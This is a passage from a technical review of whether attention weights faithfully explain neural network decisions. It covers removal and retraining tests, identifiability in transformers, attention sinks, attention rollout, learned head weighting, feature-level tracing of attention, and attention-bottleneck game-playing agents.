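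Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attention layer learns to find the informative hidden states or the encoder learns to put information in the states that get high weights. When they froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, the correlation didn't fall. When they froze the weights and retrained the encoder, it fell on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on one question-answering task (τ can be negative, so it can fall by more than 1). The attention layer therefore learns to find informative hidden states.

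They then repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with networks trained to use different weights, and the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. Each side can find support in this result. The alternative weights were not meaningless, since they also favoured hidden states that were informative about the output, but two quite different heatmaps could both pass the test.

The method is a limited test of explanations. It combines many texts, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the heatmap for any one text is right. A hidden state can also contain information about the output without having much influence on it. And the rankings became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal, so a small difference between two words in a heatmap may mean nothing.

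### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In their 2022 survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues noted a growing lack of communication between the research areas involved. Recent papers still disagree about whether the question is settled.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible from faithful explanations, found that results depended on the dataset, and warned against a general verdict. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, oversimplify this outcome by treating the dispute as resolved. They say Wiegreffe and Pinter settled it by drawing that distinction and arguing that only intervention can show an explanation is faithful. Most researchers now accept that claims about attention need testing, and the tests still have to be run for each model.

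*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows this approach with a model that predicts which laws are relevant to a court case and assigns attention weights to the sentences in the case. The paper adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention can be one explanation among several, but also checks whether predictions change after removing the most heavily weighted sentences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing a model's output among its inputs, stresses the opposing point that the output doesn't determine the attention weights.

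Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, call the question contested and extend it to small language models. Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model use its context. Dangal and Shakya raised the attention scores of these tokens, which increased their weights by 16–24%, but none of the four models clearly improved. They conclude that the tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in weight only for tokens five positions back, and some of the null results were at distances of 40 to 90.

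*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Language models compute many sets of attention weights, and for one of the models tested, a simple average of these sets was a poor guide to which parts of the input influenced the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of the input and learned how much each set should count in predicting the effect of the removals. The resulting combination worked about as well on new texts as methods that need many removals for every text. Attention weights can thus be useful evidence about a model's behaviour once they are calibrated against removals, even where the raw weights are misleading.

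### What the dispute settled

In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe say that both sides wanted faithful explanations of individual decisions, and that both found alternative attention weights that produced nearly the same predictions, though with varying success. They also agree that whether attention explains a decision depends on the dataset and the model. Attention in recurrent networks can be faithful under certain conditions, but a convincing-looking heatmap is not evidence that those conditions hold.

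The remaining disagreement is partly about what a heatmap is supposed to explain. Jain and Wallace took it as a claim about which words were responsible for the output. Under that reading, a second heatmap with the same output is a serious problem because the viewer can't tell which words those were. They would want an explanation to highlight all the plausible causes. Wiegreffe and Pinter allow a more modest reading, in which the weights give a partial view of how the network combines its hidden states, and that view isn't false just because other combinations are possible.

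On the modest reading, a large weight at "waste" in the film review means only that the network gave the hidden state there a large weight, which is true by construction. On the stronger reading, it means that the word "waste" made the network classify the review as negative. That may also be true, but the weight doesn't establish it.

Jain and Wiegreffe later worked together on a design in which the stronger reading is easier to defend. It uses attention to select part of the text, then classifies the text using only that part. If the selection leaves out "waste", for example, the classifier can't use that word. The design still doesn't explain why the first step selected those words or how the classifier used them.

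## Removing attended components and watching the output

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights identify the words that matter to a classifier. Independently, in the same year, Serrano and Smith asked whether the weights at least rank the attention layer's own components by importance. They tested only the hidden states, so the encoder's mixing of information between words doesn't by itself count against attention.

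### The removal procedure

Serrano and Smith run a trained classifier on a text and record the probability of each class. They then:

1. set one component's attention weight to zero
2. rescale the other weights to sum to 1, so that the weighted sum doesn't shrink
3. add up the weighted components again
4. rerun only the final layer, which turns the sum into class probabilities.

They compare the old and new probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and check whether the most probable class has changed, which they call a decision flip.

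The final layer is linear apart from a softmax at the end, so the effect of a removal has a simple formula. Let $r_i$ be component $i$'s readout value for a class, and let $S = \sum_j \alpha_j r_j$ be that class's score before the softmax. Removing component $i$ and rescaling changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(S - r_i)$$

The first factor grows with the weight, from 0.25 at a weight of 0.2 to 4 at a weight of 0.8. The second is the gap between the total score and the score the component would give by itself. If all the components support a class about equally, this gap is near zero, and removing even a heavily weighted one barely changes the score.

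### Removing the top component

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. They trained networks to classify questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. The hierarchical networks apply attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, while the flat networks have one attention layer over all the words. For each dataset, they trained both kinds with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes only neighbouring components) and no encoder, giving 24 models, 16 of them with encoders. They removed components only from the last attention layer, so the components are sentences in the hierarchical networks and words in the flat ones.

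Removing the top-weighted component usually changed the probabilities more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the top weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

Decision flips give a similar picture. These are the results for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders:

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Decision unchanged without top sentence | Only removing the top sentence flips it | Only removing a random sentence flips it |
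|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 90.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| IMDb | 16.2 | 85.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 89.8% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 89.6% | 8.9% | 1.9% |

When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the top sentence, so the weights do carry information about importance. Yet on every dataset, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 85% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks typically weight ten or fewer sentences per text, although IMDb reviews average more.

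### Removing components until the decision flips

A good ranking should put the components that the decision depends on near the top. Serrano and Smith removed components in order of attention weight until the decision flipped, and counted how many that took. Ideally they would have compared this count with the size of the smallest set that flips the decision, but even 16 sentences have about 65,000 subsets, too many to search. They instead compared attention with three other rankings: a random one, the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

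Ranking components by attention weight often required fewer removals than ordering them randomly. But in ten of the 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient gave a smaller set than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often gave slightly smaller sets than the gradient alone.

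The gradient has an advantage over the attention weight because it reflects how strongly a component favours the chosen class over the others. But it is less useful for choosing a single component. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the component with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the one with the highest attention weight. Removing the component with the highest product of the two flipped more decisions than using attention alone in every model.

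Flat networks with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until a large share of the words were removed, even though most texts had many words and the tasks had at least five classes. The decision flipped sooner with convolutional encoders, and much sooner without an encoder. In the networks without encoders, attention ranked components about as well as the gradient or better. Like Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith suspect that recurrent encoders mix information between words. By the formula above, such mixing would bring each readout value close to the total score, so removing any single component would have little effect.

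They conclude that attention predicts importance noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### When two components are each enough

A network may keep its decision after losing a component because another component supports the same answer. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which any one of several sentences is enough to identify the topic.

Suppose a question has three sentences, and the network chooses "sport" when the score is positive. The first two sentences mention a football match, and each has a weight of 0.45 and a readout value of 2. The third, a thank-you to the reader, has a weight of 0.10 and a readout value of −1.

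| Sentences removed | Score after rescaling | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | Sport |
| First | 1.45 | Sport |
| Second | 1.45 | Sport |
| Third | 2.00 | Sport |
| First and second | −1.00 | Not sport |

Removing any one sentence leaves the decision unchanged. Removing the third sentence changes the score most, although that sentence counts against the decision. A test that removes one component at a time would miss both reasons for the answer, while the attention weights rank them correctly.

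Rescaling the remaining weights adds to the problem. When the first sentence is removed, rescaling raises the second sentence's weight from 0.45 to 0.82, which makes up for most of the loss in the score. Without rescaling, the score would fall to 0.80 instead of 1.45.

The high share of unchanged decisions is therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation. The tests that remove several components are stronger evidence because they eventually remove the redundant ones too. In those tests, removing components in order of gradient still changed decisions with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention.

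Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. Mueller recommends searching over sets of components and testing whether adding a component produces the behaviour. In the example above, either football sentence alone gives a score of 2. Mueller also points out that causes in neural networks often add up, so each one has a measurable effect on a continuous score even if it can't flip the decision.

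In a related case, called preemption, a second cause acts only if the first is missing. Deep networks can behave this way when later components compensate for a removed one, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by removing the main components first and then measuring how much more the others matter. Ablation means removing or disabling part of a network. The same measurement reveals the redundancy in the example, where removing the second sentence lowers the score by 0.25 while the first is present, but by 2.45 after the first is removed.

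A network can appear to repair itself after a removal even when nothing in it compensates for the loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs such networks. Removing any single component doesn't flip their decision, but replacing any one component's value with its value from another input does. Serrano and Smith rerun only the final layer, so no later component can adapt in their tests either, but rescaling has a similar effect.

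### Inputs the network never saw

The main objection to removing attended components is that the output may change only because the damaged input is unlike the data the model was trained on. Bastings and Filippova raise this objection about deleting parts of the input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

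Removal at the attention layer is milder because, after rescaling, the final layer still receives a weighted average of hidden states from a real text. But this average may become unusual once many heavily weighted components are removed, particularly in a flat network when the only words left are ones that normally get almost no weight.

#### Retraining without the removed parts

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the parts of each input that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random removal. Retraining makes the damaged inputs familiar to the model, but the new model may learn to use information the original ignored. Redundancy is also still a problem, because if a review contains both "great" and "liked", the new model can rely on "liked" after "great" is removed.

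In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) deal with redundancy by re-ranking the words after each round of removal and retraining. If "liked" becomes important once "great" is missing, a faithful ranking should then put "liked" near the top. They applied this test to the kind of recurrent classifiers Jain and Wallace had studied. In the table below, 0 means a ranking did no better than random removal, and 100 means performance fell immediately to the level it reaches with every word hidden. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

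| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI (inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |

Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except SST. This result is more favourable to attention than Serrano and Smith's, but the two tests measure different things. Madsen and colleagues rank words and retrain the network, so their scores describe a type of network on a task. They acknowledge that the scores can't establish whether attention is faithful in a particular trained model.

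Tests that retrain the model can also give an explanation a better score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that several methods had produced for images. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps lead to the removal of connected patches, which hides more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. Classifiers retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

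#### Replacing a component with a typical value

Another reply is to leave the model unchanged and replace the component's value with something less disruptive than zero, such as its average or its value from another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that these replacements keep the network closer to its usual activity. They remove only what varies between inputs.

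Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's output. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, for example by making the network treat the input as a different one. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm on average. They tested this on GPT-2, using sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the average value. Most of the importance these components appeared to have when replaced with zero or the average therefore came from the replacement value.

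#### Training the model to cope with removal

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing the words plainly caused the output to change. The problem is that the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting values and other design choices, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

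Their solution is to include texts in the original training that have most of their words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Many explanations then scored worse on removal tests, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated their scores. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and adds a statistical check for unfamiliar inputs. Unlike ROAR, this training makes it possible to test individual decisions of the model in use, but it has to be done before the model is deployed.

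### Whether removal scores can be trusted

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives further reasons to treat removal scores with caution. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. For example, suppose the output is $x_1 + 5x_2$ and the inputs are 10 and 1. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the first looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each input separately changes the output by 0.5 and 2.5, so the second looks more important. They also found that the usual pixel replacements involve a trade-off between removing information thoroughly and keeping the image familiar.

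A removal measure can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Blocking access to the written reasoning changed the answers less in the model that relied on it more faithfully, when it should have changed them more.

Coding errors and chance can also make removal experiments misleading. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the removal of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that a transformer layer runs in parallel. One natural way to code the removal deletes a mixture of all the heads instead of the intended one. In the paper's example, the selected heads were only weakly distinguishable from random ones (p = 0.078), and less so in a rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274). The paper recommends comparing each removal with matched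 controls on data not used to choose the heads, whether or not the removal has an effect.

Even a carefully run test depends on what the explanation claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the highlighted parts, while sufficiency measures how much confidence remains with only those parts. In the football example, highlighting only the first sentence scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the second sentence still supports the answer, but scores well on sufficiency.

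Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose has to justify the choice between such measures. Highlighting the first football sentence by itself is correct if the heatmap is meant to show evidence that was sufficient for the decision, but not if it is meant to show which components were necessary. Attention weights don't indicate which is meant, so anyone who presents them as an explanation has to specify this before choosing a test.

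## Why attention weights are harder to read in transformers with many layers

Jain and Wallace's classifiers had one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith's had at most two. Transformers stack many attention layers and run several attention calculations in each. BERT-base, a language model used in many early studies of transformer attention, has 12 layers with 12 calculations each. For a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes 144 grids of 100 by 100 weights, or 1.44 million weights.

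### Inside a transformer

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, using the Llama family of language models. The network starts with one vector per token and updates all the vectors in each layer. An attention block first moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received:

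$$h \leftarrow h + F(h)$$

This addition is a residual connection. Because of it, a token's vector keeps its earlier content unless a later block cancels it.

An attention block contains several heads. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token, so each produces its own attention weights. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs.

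Anyone who wants to explain a prediction with attention weights therefore has to choose which layer, head and token to take them from. Even then, four things can make the weights misleading.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three tokens have one-entry value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a weighted sum of 1. Weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 also give 1, even though the middle token gets almost no weight.

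Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give the same output whenever a text is long enough. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d$ entries, a change in the weights doesn't affect the output if it satisfies $d + 1$ equations, one for each entry and one to keep the sum of the weights at 1. If $n$ is larger than $d + 1$, infinitely many changes satisfy them. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change never makes one negative. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent ways to change each token's weights without changing the output. The weights can change much less if nearly all the weight is on one token.

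Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out in the weighted sum, and call the rest effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens and differed increasingly in longer texts. Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

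The proof holds the value vectors fixed and changes only the weights, as Jain and Wallace's search did. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a similar objection, that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. With that step included, whether other weights are possible depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Even so, some of the differences between the original weights may not have affected the output. The same mathematics applies to current language models, whose prompts often have thousands of tokens while their heads typically have around a hundred dimensions.

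### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their point about vector length by running BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The model puts a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give it large weights. But the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary words. The separators contributed little once their weights were multiplied by the lengths of their vectors.

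Common words had shorter vectors too. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. So BERT reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through their vectors, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German–English translation model to match each English word with its German source. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they picked the word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest weighted vector. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. The test measured agreement with reference alignments, so it shows that the longer vectors usually belong to the right word, but not that the translation depended on them.

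### Tokens that no longer stand for their own input

By the later layers, the vector at a word contains information from much of the text. Brunner and colleagues measured this in BERT by calculating how strongly each token's vector responds to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, a token's own input had a median share of 30.6% of the influence on its vector. This share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In 30% of cases after the last layer, another token had more influence than the token's own input.

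A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest input vector, still recovered 93% of the original tokens from their vectors in the last layer. A vector can therefore contain enough information to identify its word even when it depends mostly on other words.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, while presenting *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. A heatmap would show the attention to "a" but not the copied information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries,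 the median was 0.27.

The same head can also highlight the opposite of what a viewer would expect. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A viewer who took the largest weight as support for the sentence would have picked the city that contradicts it.

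### Attention sinks

A head's weights must sum to 1 even if the head can contribute nothing useful. In many transformers, such heads put most of their weight on a single token, called an attention sink, which is often the first token regardless of its meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output.

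Researchers have proposed several reasons why sinks form. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent tokens from mixing too much. Sun and colleagues found that sinks make some heads concentrate on nearby words, but can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink, both of which look like a bright stripe in a grid of attention weights. Some sinks have a value vector near zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. Others have a value vector of normal length, which the head adds to many tokens at once. In DINOv2-G, an image model, the first kind was concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, while the second kind was concentrated in deeper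 layers.

To check this interpretation, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final image representations. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary token's value or removing the attention to it disrupted the representations. The representations were also sensitive to losing the contribution of the second kind of sink.

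Attention sinks can make removal tests misleading. Suppose a do-nothing sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did in their classifiers, makes the head's output ten times as large, so the sink looks very important even though it contributed nothing. Setting the sink's value to zero without changing the weights correctly leaves the output unchanged.

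#### Finding inactive heads

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, choosing heads separately for each input and setting their outputs to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was an output vector that was short compared with those of other heads in its layer. Relying on the weight of the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

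A head may be inactive only for some texts. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that mattered for code from GitHub but hardly for Wikipedia articles. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the first token can do serious harm even where individual sink heads can be removed with little effect.

Whether a current model has sinks depends on its design. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), adding a gate that can scale down each head's output eliminated sinks in language models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate lets a head do nothing without concentrating its attention on a sink. In image models, however, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the do-nothing sinks but increased the number that add a shared vector.

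### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to correct for mixing by tracing attention back through all the layers to the input. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the weights of all the heads in a layer into one matrix $A_l$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

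$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

Each row of $R$ gives how much a final-layer token draws on each input token, if attention weights are the proportions in which information moves.

Take the text "not good" and a model with two layers. The first row and column stand for "not", the second for "good", and each row contains the weights that one token gives to both:

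$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each matrix with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.30 \\ 0.44 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the attention weight from "good" to "not" is only 0.2. Rollout raises this to 0.44 because the first layer had already mixed much of the vector at "not" into the vector at "good".

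Rollout uses only the attention weights. If the value vector of "not" were zero in both layers, "good" would receive nothing from it, but the result would still be 0.44, so rollout also assigns influence to sinks that contribute nothing. It ignores the feed-forward blocks and assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each new vector. It also gives the same map whichever answer the viewer asks about, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, rather than of how the hidden states change.

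Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and compared the resulting ranking of words with three rankings based on attention. The third, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input word. The last two columns give average rank correlations with gradients for the same transformer and for DistilBERT, a pretrained model they used to classify film reviews. All figures are for the last layer.

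| Method | Replacing words, verb model | Gradients, verb model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout helped a lot in the small model but hardly at all in DistilBERT. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that it favours early tokens in models that attend only backwards, as most current language models do. *AtMan* (2023) confirms that it works poorly in such models. In a test of how well each method found the part of a passage that answers a question, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output.

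### Learning which heads to count

Rollout averages the heads, though some are far more informative than others. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a language model answers a question about field goals in an American football game. One head gave high weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while two others gave more weight to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report.

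Their method, AT2, learns from removals how much each head should count. It gives a source, such as a sentence in the prompt, the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is that head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and removed random halves of the input 32 times in each, by blocking attention to the removed tokens in every head. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

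Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, using 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how far the answer's probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and a plain average of the heads. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. They also tested questions that need two passages, and keeping only the high-scoring passages improved the model's answers.

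The method has some of the same limits as removal tests. Its scores are additive, so they can't represent cases where either of two sentences would be enough for the answer. They also can't isolate why the model chose one word over another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

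AT2 takes the attention weights as given. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) try to explain the weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first split each hidden state into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

If the token that attends has features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the token it attends to has features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score before the softmax splits into one term per pair of features:

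$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q f_i) \cdot (W_K g_j)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The full formula also has terms for constants and for what the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one token and a feature at another, which shows what the model used the attention for.

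Kamath and colleagues tested these accounts by strengthening or weakening a feature and checking the model's answer. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "yes". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they clash. The researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads only. Attention to "banana" fell in the heads that respond to a match and rose in those that respond to a clash, and the answer changed to "no".

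In another test, the model had to complete a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated. When the other heads' attention was held fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

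This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because changing the proposed reason for the attention in the experiments changed the answer. But it comes from a few worked examples, and parts of some explanations were missing because the features did not capture everything in the hidden states. The method also explains scores rather than weights, so a pair of features that raises every token's score equally would appear important even though it leaves the weights unchanged. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), takes a related approach, dividing the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and attributing the scores to them.

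An explanation of an attention head may be right for one text but not in general. Luger and colleagues found that a head known for measuring line length also links the pieces of long words and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its features suggested that it would link the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

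## Attention maps in game-playing agents

A heatmap from one layer of a transformer leaves out what the other layers do. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem in an agent that plays Atari video games, a common test for reinforcement learning. All the information the agent gets from the screen has to pass through a single attention layer.

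### The attention bottleneck

At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. A vision network turns the screen, which is 210 by 160 pixels, into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position gets a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120 numbers.
2. The agent appends 64 fixed numbers to each key and value. They encode the position in the grid and never change. Mott and colleagues call them the spatial basis.
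3. A small network computes four queries from the policy network's own memory of the previous time step, without using the new image.
4. Each query produces attention weights over the 540 positions through dot products and a softmax. The agent then adds up the weighted values, which gives one vector per query, called an answer.
5. The policy network receives the four answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward, and chooses an action.

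The agent needs the spatial basis because a sum is the same in whatever order its terms come, so the answers would otherwise say little about where anything is. The spatial basis also splits each attention score in two:

$$q \cdot k_p = q_{\text{what}} \cdot c_p + q_{\text{where}} \cdot s_p$$

Here $c_p$ is the part of the key that depends on the image at position $p$, and $s_p$ is the fixed part. Suppose a query in a racing game gives every car a "what" score of 3. If the query's "where" part adds 2 for positions just ahead of the player, a car there gets about seven times the weight of a car elsewhere.

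The current image can reach the policy only through the answers, so if a position has a weight of zero for all four queries, its value vector cannot affect the action at that step. ConPE's weights don't guarantee this, because the plain embedding reaches the policy at full strength whatever the weights are.

The guarantee covers positions in the grid, which don't correspond exactly to places on the screen. With the network sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each position takes input from a square of 20 by 20 pixels. A recurrent layer then lets information spread to neighbouring positions at every time step. A bright spot in the map could therefore be important because of an object that was somewhere else a few frames earlier, much as the hidden state at one word can contain information about another.

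The policy network also has its own memory, so an action may depend on something the agent attended to much earlier. The maps don't show how the policy uses the attended information either. If a map highlights a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent could be fleeing it or chasing it.

### Strategies and scores

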